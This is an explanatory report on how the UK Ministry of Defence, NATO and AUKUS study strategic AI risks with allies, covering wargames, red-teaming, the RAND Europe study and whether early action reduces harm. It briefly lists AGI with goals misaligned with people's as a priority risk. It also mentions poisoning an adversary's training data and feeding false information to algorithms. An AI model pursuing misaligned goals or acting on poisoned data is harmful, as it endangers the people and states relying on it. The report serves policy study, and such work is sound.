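# How defence ministries study strategic AI risks with allies, and whether acting early reduces harm

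## What strategic AI risk is and how ministries look for it early

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) set a goal of investigating strategic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and addressing them early with allies. The US Department of Defense and NATO, among others, do similar work. It consists mostly of studies, exercises and talks. Officials try to anticipate how AI might affect relations between states, and to change plans, purchases or agreements while that is still easy.

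A strategic AI risk is a danger from AI that affects whole states or the relations between them, such as a crisis that escalates into war, a shift in the balance of power or the loss of nuclear stability. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a study from a Washington think tank, uses the term only for a higher risk of armed conflict or nuclear war. The British defence ministry also counts slower changes, in which AI shifts a region's balance of power without armed conflict. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, study these slower changes in a report that the MIT Security Studies Program describes. They ask how AI could affect the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace.

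### Strategic and tactical risk

A tactical risk concerns a single system or engagement. Suppose an autonomous drone's software misclassifies a farm vehicle as a missile launcher and the drone destroys the vehicle. People die, the commander grounds the fleet, engineers look for the fault, and the damage usually goes no further.

A strategic risk could arise, for example, if two nuclear-armed states both used AI to sift warnings and recommend responses, because a crisis between them could then move faster than their leaders can telephone each other. The Ministry of Defence names escalation at machine speed as one way AI could upset strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate. It also thinks AI could help stability through better modelling and better-informed decisions. Such escalation may occur even when each system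 does exactly what its makers intended, so testing one system by itself will not expose the danger.

Tactical failures can also grow into strategic ones. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the British government, points out that many small effects may add up at the strategic level. Even a single error can have strategic effects if it comes at a bad moment. When an uncrewed vehicle behaves strangely near a border, the government on the other side cannot easily tell whether the cause is a deliberate move, a software fault or a hacker. The British ministry therefore wants confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications or codes of conduct, to lower the chance of misreading another state.

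### The tools

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes the procedure. Up to ten people from different backgrounds read sources they don't usually use, including specialist journals, foreign newspapers, scientists' social media posts and other organisations' scans. Each writes about a page a week on something new and why it might matter, so ten people produce about sixty pages in six weeks. At a half-day workshop, they place the findings on a grid of likelihood against impact and pick perhaps four to eight for a short report to policy officials. GO-Science advises them to keep some items that look unlikely but would do great damage. This advice is essential for strategic AI risks, because a nuclear crisis is one such item. Scanners will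 still miss developments that their sources don't cover.

Scenarios build on these results with stories about several different futures, usually four in the GO-Science method. Officials use them to stress-test a policy by asking how it would hold up in each future. Scenarios do not assume, as forecasting models do when they extend past trends, that the world will keep working in the same way. The drawback is that a scenario normally has no probability attached, so nobody can later judge it right or wrong.

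The largest British product of this kind is the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*. Its seventh edition looks ahead to 2055 and sets out six drivers of change, 22 trends and five scenarios. It is written for long-term planners in the ministry and the rest of government. The ministry says earlier editions informed the National Security Strategy and the National Risk Assessment. The unit that produces it became Defence Futures in July 2024, and the ministry has since restructured it again.

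A wargame is a structured simulation in which people or AI models make decisions in an invented conflict. The organisers supply an aim, a scenario, data, and rules for deciding what happens when players' choices clash. The game produces a record of decisions and consequences and, with luck, questions nobody had thought to ask. Commanders use wargames for training, planners to test plans, and senior officials before making a real decision.

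The Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) gives a good early example. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel with 42 vessels in seven days. In the game, only 22 transports were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before British help could affect the outcome. Planners then reworked the mobilisation and the crossing.

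The ministry acknowledges that no two wargames run alike, because players choose differently and chance plays a part. A single run can show that an outcome is plausible, but not that it is probable. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said in 1950 that American officers had played out the war with Japan so often that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. That record is impressive, but it rests on one man's recollection after a victory.

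Red-teaming means having a group challenge a plan or system to find its weaknesses. The findings should reach the plan's owner before the decision is made. The Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) stresses that the challenge must be independent. In Britain, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the Defence Secretary, does much of this work. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post, reported that the office had about 25 people and had run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years. The post acknowledges that challenge does not always succeed, but it doesn't give a figure for how often plans changed afterwards, which would be more interesting than the number of exercises.

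The other half of that office's name, net assessment, is a long-range comparison of one's own military position with a rival's. A Department of Defense directive defines it as a comparison of military, technological, political, economic and other factors. An intelligence agency studies the adversary, but a net assessor has to be equally critical of their own side, according to an article on the Space Force website. For AI, the comparison has to cover much more than whose models score best. RAND's *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* counts access to talent, data and computing power among the factors that decide who gains, along with how well a country governs the technology. Net assessments normally go to the most senior leaders. Under the directive, the Pentagon's director of net assessment reports directly to the Secretary of Defense.

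### Why bring in allies, and what it costs

A ministry could use all of these tools alone, but one reason to work with allies is that they see different things. The 2018 edition of *Global Strategic Trends* drew on the horizon scanners of partner nations, according to Foresight Projects' *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow?* (2018). A German lieutenant colonel told Strategic Command (2023) in an interview that he worked inside the British foresight team for the seventh edition.

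Shared systems are another reason. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that most vulnerabilities in military AI are the same kind as older cyber risks, but that their consequences grow once an alliance depends on the technology. If several NATO members rely on the same decision-support software, someone who tampers with its data may impair the whole alliance's ability to see what is happening and make decisions. A member that tests carefully can still be affected by a fault that came in through another member.

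The Ministry of Defence also expects to have more influence over international rules as part of a coalition than alone, which seems right for a medium-sized power. It adds that Britain must also talk to potential adversaries. A code of conduct agreed only among allies does little to stop an adversary from misreading what a drone is doing.

Secrecy is the clearest problem. A good red-team report lists a ministry's own weaknesses, so the ministry will hesitate to share it with anyone, including allies. The Ministry of Defence notes that organisers of Cold War wargames seldom released the findings, either for political reasons or because they were classified. Secrecy also causes problems within each country. Black and colleagues observe that many AI experts lack security clearances, so the people who understand the technology may never see the plan. Officials can share a version with the sensitive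 details removed, but this tends to remove the useful parts as well.

Time is harder to quantify. A ministry can change its own doctrine alone, but every partner's lawyers and ministers have to clear a common position, and the most reluctant partner often determines how long that takes. A warning that came early for one country may therefore be late by the time the group agrees on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

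Acting early has a more basic difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In Collingridge's words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), because nobody yet knows enough about a new technology's effects to say how it should be changed. By the time the effects are clear, changing the technology is slow and expensive.

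A technology becomes harder to control as people and institutions adapt to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that groups with an interest in keeping the technology emerge and resist restrictions. In a military setting, those groups include contractors, trained crews and the officers who wrote the doctrine. Control is also harder because a rival now has the same equipment and will not give it up first.

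Collingridge thought people could keep some control over a technology by making decisions they can correct later. He advised keeping several options open, preferring technology that tolerates error, and avoiding dependence on a few very large and specialised installations. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, criticises scholars for citing the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. A defence ministry following his advice might keep crews trained in the manual procedure after an AI system has taken over the job. This kind of early action does not require anyone to predict the harm correctly, which is a large advantage when the harm is a war that has never happened.

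Military AI fits Collingridge's dilemma imperfectly because the dilemma assumes that somebody can steer a technology at the start. Black and colleagues stress that most progress in AI comes from private companies developing for commercial customers. Defence ministries have limited influence over what those companies build. Ministries do control what they buy, how their forces may use it, and what they promise other states, so those are the places to look for early action.

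### Four steps from warning to less harm

Early work on a risk reduces harm only if somebody notices the risk, those who must act agree that it is real and agree on a response, they act in time, and the action works. Any case can fail at any of these steps, whether or not it concerns AI, and success at one step is not evidence of success at the next.

A small calculation shows how quickly the losses build up. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real programme. Each is the chance of success at one step, given success at the step before, and success at the last step means that the action removes the harm completely:

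0.7 (noticing) × 0.5 (agreeing) × 0.5 (acting in time) × 0.6 (reducing the harm) = 0.105

The whole effort removes about 10% of the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability), even though none of the four numbers looks very bad. For example, a ministry that notices seven dangers in ten is doing fairly well.

The ministry may be able to improve one of these steps. If better scanning raises the first number from 0.7 to 0.9, the result is 13.5%. If quicker decisions raise the third from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is about 19%. Even perfect scanning, which would raise the first number to 1, would give only 15%. Because the numbers are multiplied, an extra percentage point raises the result most at the weakest step.

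This should worry anyone who runs a foresight office, because horizon scanning, scenarios and net assessment mostly help with the first step. Wargames and red teams can help with the second and third when the right people take part. Grierson's game was raised in Parliament because one of its designers made sure of it.

The model leaves out how the steps affect one another. For example, an earlier warning gives people more time to agree. The model also ignores differences in how hard the improvements are to make. Hiring five more analysts is much easier than making thirty governments decide faster. It also omits the harm from false alarms and from actions that make matters worse, such as a rushed countermeasure that frightens the other side.

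### Why success is hard to prove

Crediting a policy with preventing harm requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. When no harm occurs, the record looks the same whether officials prevented it or it was never coming. GO-Science acknowledges this problem with its own methods, saying that proving afterwards that foresight work caused a good result "will be hard".

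A decade without harm is only weak evidence that a policy works. Suppose, again for illustration, that a danger has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if nobody acts, and that officials adopt a policy they think is equally likely to halve this chance or to do nothing. If ten years then pass without harm, their confidence in the policy should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because a harmless decade had a 90% chance of happening if the policy works and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Reaching 90% confidence would take nineteen such decades in a row.

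By the same reasoning, a disaster does not prove that a policy failed, since the disaster might have been more likely or worse without it. The absence of an AI-driven war is also almost worthless as evidence about anyone's strategy. Better evidence comes from events frequent enough to count, or from comparing governments that acted with similar ones that did not. Where neither is available, researchers can check documents to see whether a warning changed a plan, which at least tests the first three steps.

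Records give fairly solid evidence that Grierson's wargame changed British mobilisation plans. The Ministry of Defence goes further, saying that decisions following the game put the British army in the right place in 1914 and contributed to Germany's defeat in the first campaign of the war. That may be true, but it rests on a guess about what planners would otherwise have done over the next nine years. The ministry also lists the Entente Cordiale with France among the game's results, but the two countries signed it in April 1904, the year before Grierson began.

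## The British Ministry of Defence and its study of strategic AI risks

In chapter 5 of its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the British Ministry of Defence set out to investigate strategic AI risks, influence how AI develops around the world, and promote security and stability. These goals are much broader than the question Grierson had to answer in 1905, which was whether Britain could get an army across the Channel in time.

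### What the ministry promised in 2022

In section 5.3, on future security policy, the Ministry of Defence promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI. Most of its examples are less extreme. Automated disinformation and forged videos might turn the public against a British operation or, at worst, paralyse national decision-making. Bottlenecks in semiconductor supply might become a strategic weakness. Officials also wanted to study cyber, space and nuclear risks together because, for example, an attack on a satellite could stop a warning system from detecting a missile launch.

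The ministry said it would contribute wargames, red-teaming and scenario studies to the central government bodies that handle science and technology strategy. It would also work on strategic studies with allies, academics and civil society. Officials hoped to learn from finance, where fiercely competing firms have accepted rules that limit shocks. Stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to find out whether bad news or a software fault caused the fall.

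The ministry also promised that if an adversary uses AI in an attack on Britain, ministers will consider how the AI was used, as well as the harm it did, when they decide how to respond. This is presumably meant to deter reckless use. It can only work if Britain can find out afterwards what the adversary's software did and who was responsible. The ministry promised to ensure that too, but did not explain how.

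The ministry divided responsibility for this work, writing that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence." Its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team at head office, sets the rules for developing and using AI, while a separate Defence AI Centre handles research and technical questions. The ministry's second most senior civil servant and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff were to oversee the strategy and review it every year. The policy unit was to lead an update after two years, in mid-2024.

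The promises on strategic risk were also loose. The strategy gave every military command six months to respond formally, but it set no deadline for a wargame or a joint study with allies. The work in section 5.3 was not among the ministry's four immediate priorities, which were better data, the new AI centre, its approach to ethics, and technology roadmaps.

Within about a week of publication, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had noticed some of these weaknesses. It urged the ministry to set up an advisory panel specifically on extreme risks from AI in defence, and suggested the "three lines" model that many companies use to assign responsibility for risk. In that model, the managers who run an activity own its risks, a separate team sets standards and monitors them, and internal auditors check both. Applying the model to strategic AI risks would have forced the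 ministry to decide who owned them.

### The RAND Europe study

In March 2024, three months before the refresh was due, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned RAND Europe to make a first map of the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. The two departments thought most earlier research had dealt with the tactical level or with non-military topics such as AI safety. The government published the resulting study, by Black and colleagues, that October.

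Black and colleagues had one month for their research. They reviewed about 200 publications, chosen from a list of 1,500, on the policies of nine countries and the rules that governments have made for other technologies. They interviewed 54 officials and experts for up to an hour each. They also drew on seven workshops and webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. RAND staff spoke at three of the events, and Black gave evidence to both inquiries, so some of this material was the team's own opinion.

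Most of the interviewees worked in Britain, with some from continental Europe and the United States. They included staff from the ministry, NATO, Google DeepMind, several universities, and companies that sell AI to armed forces, such as Palantir. No Chinese or Russian institution is on the list. This gap matters because misreading rivals is one of the main dangers under study. Black and colleagues report some evidence that countries overstate their rivals' progress with military AI and assume that rivals are more willing to give up human control than they may be. A mostly British group of experts could easily share that bias.

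#### The framework

The framework builds on earlier work for the British and American net assessment offices. A country's *potential* for advantage consists of its society, economy, defence organisations and military capability. Its *propensity* for advantage is how well it turns these into results, which depends on sound strategy, departments that work together and clear signals to other states.

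Suppose two countries have similar numbers of engineers, chips and drones, and so about equal potential. In one, the army and navy buy software that cannot exchange data, and diplomats cannot explain to a neighbour what the drones may do without orders. That country will get less out of its equipment than the other and be more likely to enter a crisis by mistake.

Black and colleagues then ask how the effects differ between actors and between types of conflict. The actors are superpowers, middle powers such as Britain, small states, and non-state groups, which include AI companies as well as terrorists. The types of conflict range from peacetime competition through deterrence and crisis to conventional and nuclear war. The same system can help in one type of conflict and do damage in another. For example, software that finds missile launchers quickly might deter an attack in peacetime, but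 in a crisis the owner of the launchers may decide to fire them before they are destroyed.

This is a useful way to make officials think beyond the first effect of a new system. Its drawback is that it treats two different risks as one problem. Britain might fall behind a rival, or the two might stumble into a war that neither wants. Buying AI faster may reduce the first risk while increasing the second. The team acknowledges the tension between competing and cooperating, calling it "a delicate dance", but gives officials no rule for deciding which to prioritise.

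#### Ten priorities, without probabilities

The team picked ten priority issues and rated how bad each could become. On their scale, a *significant* issue could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile competition short of war, a *severe* issue could do so in a conventional war, and a *catastrophic* issue could cause a catastrophe or an existential threat.

| Level of the framework | Priority issues | Those the team considers most pressing |
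|---|---|---|
| Within a country | Economic disruption; manipulated information; changes in the productivity, mass and lethality of armed forces | Manipulated information |
| By type of actor | Erosion of international rules and institutions; AI-enabled repression; stronger non-state groups | Stronger non-state groups, especially if AI helps them make biological weapons |
| By type of conflict | The balance between attack and defence; escalation; nuclear deterrence | All three, which the team treats as linked |
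| Wider trend | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals do not match people's | AGI |

AGI here means a system that can learn and apply knowledge across a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. In 2024 Black and colleagues called it "largely theoretical at this point", but they put it on the list because it could cause great harm and an international response would take a long time to negotiate. They also argued that governments do not have to choose between near-term and existential risks, since large governments and companies have enough people to work on both.

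The ratings contain no estimates of likelihood because the team thought the uncertainty was too great. With only a month for the work, this was probably the honest choice. But a ministry with a limited budget has to know how likely a danger is as well as how bad. If a catastrophic outcome would do 1,000 times as much harm as a severe one but is 10,000 times less likely, the severe outcome has ten times the expected harm, and an official who relied on the ratings would rank the two in the wrong order.

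For cases like this, the team recommends choosing the policies that governments would regret least across many plausible futures, rather than the best policy for the future that looks most likely. The team also recommends that governments urgently carry out a fuller assessment and keep updating it, for example by giving AI more space in national risk registers.

#### Lessons from eleven other fields

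Black and colleagues reviewed eleven fields, from nuclear weapons to social media, to see what has worked before, and found a mixed record. American and Soviet talks achieved little in the 1950s, and it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty a year later. Many states gave up landmines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. States made progress in destroying chemical weapons under a treaty, but negotiators never agreed on how to verify compliance with the treaty on biological weapons. Civil aviation has done better, partly because governments have strong economic reasons to follow common standards.

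The team mostly advises patience. Governments should talk to adversaries as well as friends, settle easier questions first, and use the trust this builds to negotiate firmer agreements that inspectors can verify. AI makes some of this harder. Limits on it are more difficult to verify than limits on missiles, which an inspector can count, because nobody can tell from a distance how much autonomy a drone's software has. AI may also play a part in the decisions diplomats are trying to make safer. But it depends on chips, electricity and skilled people, and governments can influence where these go.

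These precedents are discouraging for a ministry that wants to act early. The team warns of a serious risk that meaningful progress will come only after a disaster or near-disaster, as it did with nuclear weapons. One of their examples is more encouraging. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, which none of them had yet done. However, the team had no time to examine whether that treaty, or any of the others, caused the restraint that followed.

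The eleven fields do not include finance, although the ministry singled it out in 2022. Traders have decades of experience with programs that react to one another faster than people can follow, and the ministry fears a military crisis might escalate in the same way.

#### The policy tools

The recommendations fall into three groups: helping friendly forces adopt AI, holding back adversaries and terrorists, and influencing international rules.

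Black and colleagues want governments to adopt AI by buying systems that do 60–80% of the job and improving them with feedback from users. They also want governments to make their countries more resilient to accidents and hostile use. To hold adversaries back, they suggest controlling chip exports, protecting training data better, and monitoring electricity use to find hidden computing centres. They also suggest tampering with an adversary's training data or persuading its commanders to distrust their own software.

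The ideas for international rules are the most directly relevant to strategic risk. States could signal how much autonomy their uncrewed vehicles have during a crisis. They could also agree not to jam each other's vehicles, so that a drone can always contact a human decision-maker. The team thinks small groups of states should start on nuclear and biological risks without waiting for a global agreement.

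They quote an earlier study that gives some grounds for optimism, in which Michael Horowitz and others compare the search for rules on military AI more to a coordination problem than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so promises are unreliable without enforcement. In a coordination problem, each side is content to follow the rule as long as it expects the others to, so even a non-binding agreement can work. Which comparison fits better probably depends on the rule. States gain little from confusion over what a drone's signal means, but they could gain a good deal by secretly fielding a faster weapon.

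The team expects the three groups of tools to reinforce one another, but some may conflict. If Britain tampers with the data behind an adversary's warning system, the system may report an attack that isn't happening, which is the kind of error confidence-building measures are meant to prevent. The team proposes agreements not to target nuclear command systems with AI, but a false alarm in a conventional system can also start a war.

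#### What a month's work can establish

In a month, researchers can find out what informed people worry about and organise those worries sensibly, but they cannot establish whether the worries are justified. The fifty-four interviews are also not fifty-four independent pieces of evidence, because specialists in a small field read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Black and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present their findings as a basis for further research.

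The RAND team's suggestions for that research include wargames, scenario analysis, net assessment and red-teaming of possible government policies. In 2022, the ministry had promised wargames, red-teaming and scenario studies. Either it had done little of this work in the two years since, or it had done it in secret and the RAND team could not use it in a public report. Both are plausible, and either way outsiders can see little of the work.

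### What followed the study

When the government published the study, it promised follow-on work that would explore the issues in more detail and inform Britain's strategy for international engagement. The study's official page does not list any. A year later, the study's lead researcher described AI as a "cognitive" revolution in warfare in a three-page article for a Royal Air Force publication, *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (Black, 2025). The article can't take the place of the wargames and net assessments his team had asked for.

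#### The refresh and the Defence Committee

The refresh of the strategy was due in June 2024. Britain held a general election the next month, and the new government began a Strategic Defence Review. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), published in January, records that the government had not said whether it would revise or replace the strategy, and the committee asked it to decide.

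The committee's main finding was a "say-do gap". Ministers and generals spoke of AI as a revolution in warfare, but the ministry awarded few AI contracts and few projects got past small trials. Two and a half years after the strategy appeared, only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own. The Navy had a roadmap but did not publish it. According to the defence scholar Simona Soare, the ministry had an implementation plan for the whole department, but it was not public either, so outsiders could not judge progress against it. Keith Dear, an executive at the technology company Fujitsu, called the strategy's objectives "hard to disagree with" but too vague to tell whether the ministry had met them.

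Some witnesses wanted a new edition of the strategy, but Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought a new edition would always be out of date by the time it appeared. The House of Commons Defence Committee recommended updating the approach continuously in small steps, as engineers do with software. That seems sensible for choosing equipment but works less well for agreements with other countries, whose officials need a position that stays the same long enough to negotiate over.

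In RAND's terms, the committee was complaining about Britain's propensity for advantage. Its inquiry covered industry, skills, procurement and cooperation with allies, including AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United States. It did not examine lethal autonomous weapons, because a House of Lords committee had reported on them in December 2023. It also did not ask whether the ministry had studied escalation or other strategic risks, so the strongest parliamentary pressure on the ministry was to adopt AI faster.

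#### Responsible AI

The ministry has done more about the safety of its own systems. Alongside the strategy, it published *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a policy paper on how it would develop and use AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, listed the paper's five ethical principles as human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In 2024 the ministry turned these into detailed instructions in a manual called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, or Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936.

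Under JSP 936, each of the ministry's seventeen parts, from the Army to the organisation that builds Britain's nuclear warheads, appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officers make sure that specialists collect evidence on whether a system is safe and lawful, that staff have training, and that someone senior hears about serious risks, but they do not test systems themselves. Once a year each officer submits a statement on how well their organisation follows the ethical principles, with evidence that an auditor could check.

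The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements and describes the work as at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority reported not yet using AI. Because the ministry is reporting on itself, its praise is somewhat less reliable, but its admissions are fairly credible.

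The ministry states in the introduction that the document does not address the wider impacts of AI adoption. The ministry points instead to its international talks on autonomous weapons and related strategic challenges, including those at the United Nations. An ethics panel of internal and external experts, set up in 2021, had met ten times by October 2025. But it too deals with principles and policies for the ministry's own use of AI.

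JSP 936 provides for named officers, annual statements and evidence that auditors can check, while the 2022 strategy provided nothing similar for strategic risks. Under JSP 936, managers handle most risks locally and pass the larger ones upwards, but a local manager may never learn of a danger that arises between a British system and a foreign one.

#### The letter of June 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence says the 2025 Strategic Defence Review treats AI and digital warfare as key to making the armed forces stronger and safer, and commits Britain to world-leading innovation in autonomous systems. In a 2026 letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry's leaders wrote that AI models had surpassed "PhD-level intelligence" and that capabilities were doubling every four months. They argued that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries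 or lose its operational advantage.

The letter announced a taskforce to bring AI into intelligence analysis, operations under electronic attack, military planning and swarms of uncrewed vehicles. It also promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" to replace the 2022 refresh, which was by then two years late.

Three of the 22 actions in the letter resemble the work in section 5.3. The UK Ministry of Defence will keep a running assessment of its adversaries' military AI and a running brief on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It will also assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities for deterrence. The two running documents are better than a one-off study because officials can correct them as the technology changes. The deterrence assessment has no date, and the letter does not mention escalation, strategic stability or existential risk.

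Two other actions concern dependence on foreign technology. The ministry wants its staff to have frontier models at every level of secrecy as soon as possible, and it will work with the US government to get access to American models. RAND's team had warned that reliance on foreign suppliers can limit a country's freedom of action. An ally could weaken Britain unintentionally by switching off a model or restricting its use in a crisis. In the letter, the ministry proposes buying from several suppliers and making it easier for small British companies to compete. This would reduce the risk but not remove it while the best models are American.

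Ministerial turnover is another difficulty. John Healey signed the letter as Defence Secretary on 10 June. Dan Jarvis held the post by 25 June, the date of *Letter to the Chair* (Jarvis and Campbell, 2026), which was sent to a House of Lords committee about scrutiny of nuclear spending. A long-term programme on strategic risk has to survive many such changes, and a new minister can more easily drop a promise that has no date or owner.

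### How far the work got along the four steps

The ministry deserves credit for writing about existential risk, machine-speed escalation and AI in nuclear systems five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was less good at foreseeing how the technology would develop. Faculty AI, a British company that works with the ministry, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that advances in large language models had made some of the key assumptions in the ministry's AI strategy obsolete within two years. The warnings about escalation remained valid because they did not depend on any particular kind of AI.

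The British defence and foreign ministries commissioned the RAND study together, which matters because diplomats would have to negotiate most of the measures in it. But no ally co-sponsored the study or adopted its list of priorities. Black and colleagues found that Britain, the United States, Russia and China interpret the evidence on AI risks differently, which makes it harder for them to agree on what to tackle first.

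The ministry's own figure for AI progress is the strongest evidence that it is acting too slowly. If capabilities double every four months, each edition of a strategy refreshed every two years would face systems 64 times as capable as the last edition did. Over four years the factor is about 4,000. The doubling time has not been constant, and it is far from clear what "64 times as capable" would mean for a warning system or a drone. Still, officials who believe anything like this figure can't also believe that a strategy from 2022 will be adequate until its replacement is ready.

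Nobody can yet show that any of this work has reduced harm. The public documents contain no clear example of the RAND study changing even a plan, a purchase or a commitment. Britain's pledge to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons is the firmest commitment in this area, but the ministry made it in the 2022 strategy, almost two years before it commissioned the study.

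## Shared foresight and testing among allies: NATO and AUKUS

Britain commissioned the RAND study alone, but it also studies military AI with allies through NATO and AUKUS. NATO's 32 members pool their research on new technologies and have agreed on principles for using AI. The three AUKUS members, Australia, Britain and the United States, test drones and other AI-enabled equipment together.

### How 32 countries arrive at a common view

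Scientists from national laboratories, universities and companies do most of the research at NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). NATO STO's *2024 Highlights* counts more than 5,000 of them, working on over 400 activities under eight committees. A board of senior defence science officials from the member countries sets the overall direction, according to NATO STO's *CPoW 2024*. Many projects are narrow. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes one from January 2026, in which a task group studied how to balance human decisions with growing autonomy.

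Every two or three years the STO also publishes a broad report on technology trends. For one of these, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, staff in the office of NATO's Chief Scientist drew on the STO's research, several surveys of its experts and two workshops. They also used AI tools to help analyse national strategies and think tank reports. The acknowledgements name defence research bodies from Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden, as well as Japan's defence ministry and the arms company Leonardo. They list no American or French government body, although American and French experts may have answered the surveys.

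The staff identified six trends, one of which is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. Each trend has a rating from 0 to 10 for its expected impact on NATO and an estimate of when, between 2025 and 2045, it will reach full maturity. An official could not safely use these ratings to decide which risks to tackle. AI and quantum technology share one rating, even though NATO STO calls them fundamentally very different. The impact ratings also combine benefits and dangers, so an AI system that wins battles and one that starts a war by accident could both get a 9.

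The chapter on AI mostly compares American and Chinese spending, talent and research, and it also advises allies to pool their resources. The most relevant warning about strategic risk, a single sentence in another chapter, is that experts doubt traditional crisis communication can cope with the spread of AI. That sentence cites an article about Chinese scholars who think AI could escalate a conflict. Their concern is mildly encouraging, because a hotline or a code of conduct is much easier to negotiate when both sides fear the same thing.

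*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises the STO for treating technological progress mainly as a matter of new tools and neglecting countries outside the West. Misreading outsiders is a strategic risk, though some of this narrowness is reasonable in an alliance that exists to defend its members. The STO's data had a similar gap in 2023. Its automated analysis of scientific publications did not yet cover patents or non-English articles, so it probably missed some of China's work. The STO called the analysis "more indicative than definitive".

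The trends report is public and aimed at senior leaders. The STO presents it as advice, and neither NATO nor any government has to adopt its conclusions. Other studies have a smaller audience. The STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022), which reviews the organisation's AI research from 2010 to 2021, is unclassified, but its cover restricts distribution to NATO, member governments, their contractors and other approved recipients.

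The STO also began a horizon scan on AI with the NCI Agency, which runs much of NATO's information technology. The NCI Agency's *NATO launches artificial intelligence strategic initiative* (2022) reports that the work started with a workshop in The Hague in May 2022. More than 80 experts came from research institutes, industry and universities in allied and partner countries. Guarguaglini's *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* explains that the method brings scientists and military staff together. According to FedScoop, they examine the state of the art in AI, its outlook for the next ten years, its military relevance and possible investments, and a smaller group then continues the work.

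These questions are good for deciding what to buy but less suited to finding out how a rival might misread what NATO has bought. The scan's timing was also awkward, because it began six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, NATO STO still listed the scan among its activities in 2023, so the experts had a chance to consider the new models.

### How adversaries might attack allied AI

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, asks how an adversary might counter the alliance's AI and how that would affect escalation. The Atlantic Council conducted the study, and NATO's Chief Scientist funded it. The study began with horizon scanning and interviews. Policy experts and scholars then challenged its assumptions at a closed workshop in Washington, and Kunertova used the results to write scenarios. The workshop was unclassified and followed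 the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes people more candid, but it also means readers can't tell whose opinions they are reading.

The experts thought an adversary would most likely blind the sensors on reconnaissance aircraft and satellites, spread false information to confuse the algorithms, damage undersea cables, or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, followed by its data and algorithms, with computing power the least vulnerable. An operator may fall for a phishing message, trust the machine too much, or forget how to do the job without it. Kunertova therefore recommends backup systems that crews have practised using, which would help whatever caused the failure.

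The scenarios combine two questions, whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes adversaries feel more threatened:

| Scenario | Real advantage? | More threatened? | Kunertova's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded opportunism | Yes | No | Most plausible. Sabotage and disinformation increase, but the risk of escalation stays low. |
| Brave new world | Yes | Yes | Less likely but most dangerous. States develop nuclear weapons designed to disable AI systems. |
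| Minority report | No | Yes | Hype drives a race, and nuclear powers mistake exercises for preparations to attack. |
| AI fatigue | No | No | Least likely. It serves as a baseline. |

Ranking the scenarios by likelihood is an improvement on the RAND study, which rated only severity, but Kunertova gives no probabilities.

#### Effects and escalation

At the workshop, participants considered an invented attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven possible responses by how far each might escalate the conflict. Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, came first. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and laser or microwave weapons came next. Participants thought sanctions would work too slowly to be an immediate response. They judged a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse to be the least likely and most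 escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

Participants cared about the target, the physical damage and the casualties, but little about whether the attackers had used AI. They saw enemy troops nearby as more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. Kunertova also cites an earlier wargame study in which attacks on large drones were less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. That result makes sense if governments respond mainly to deaths.

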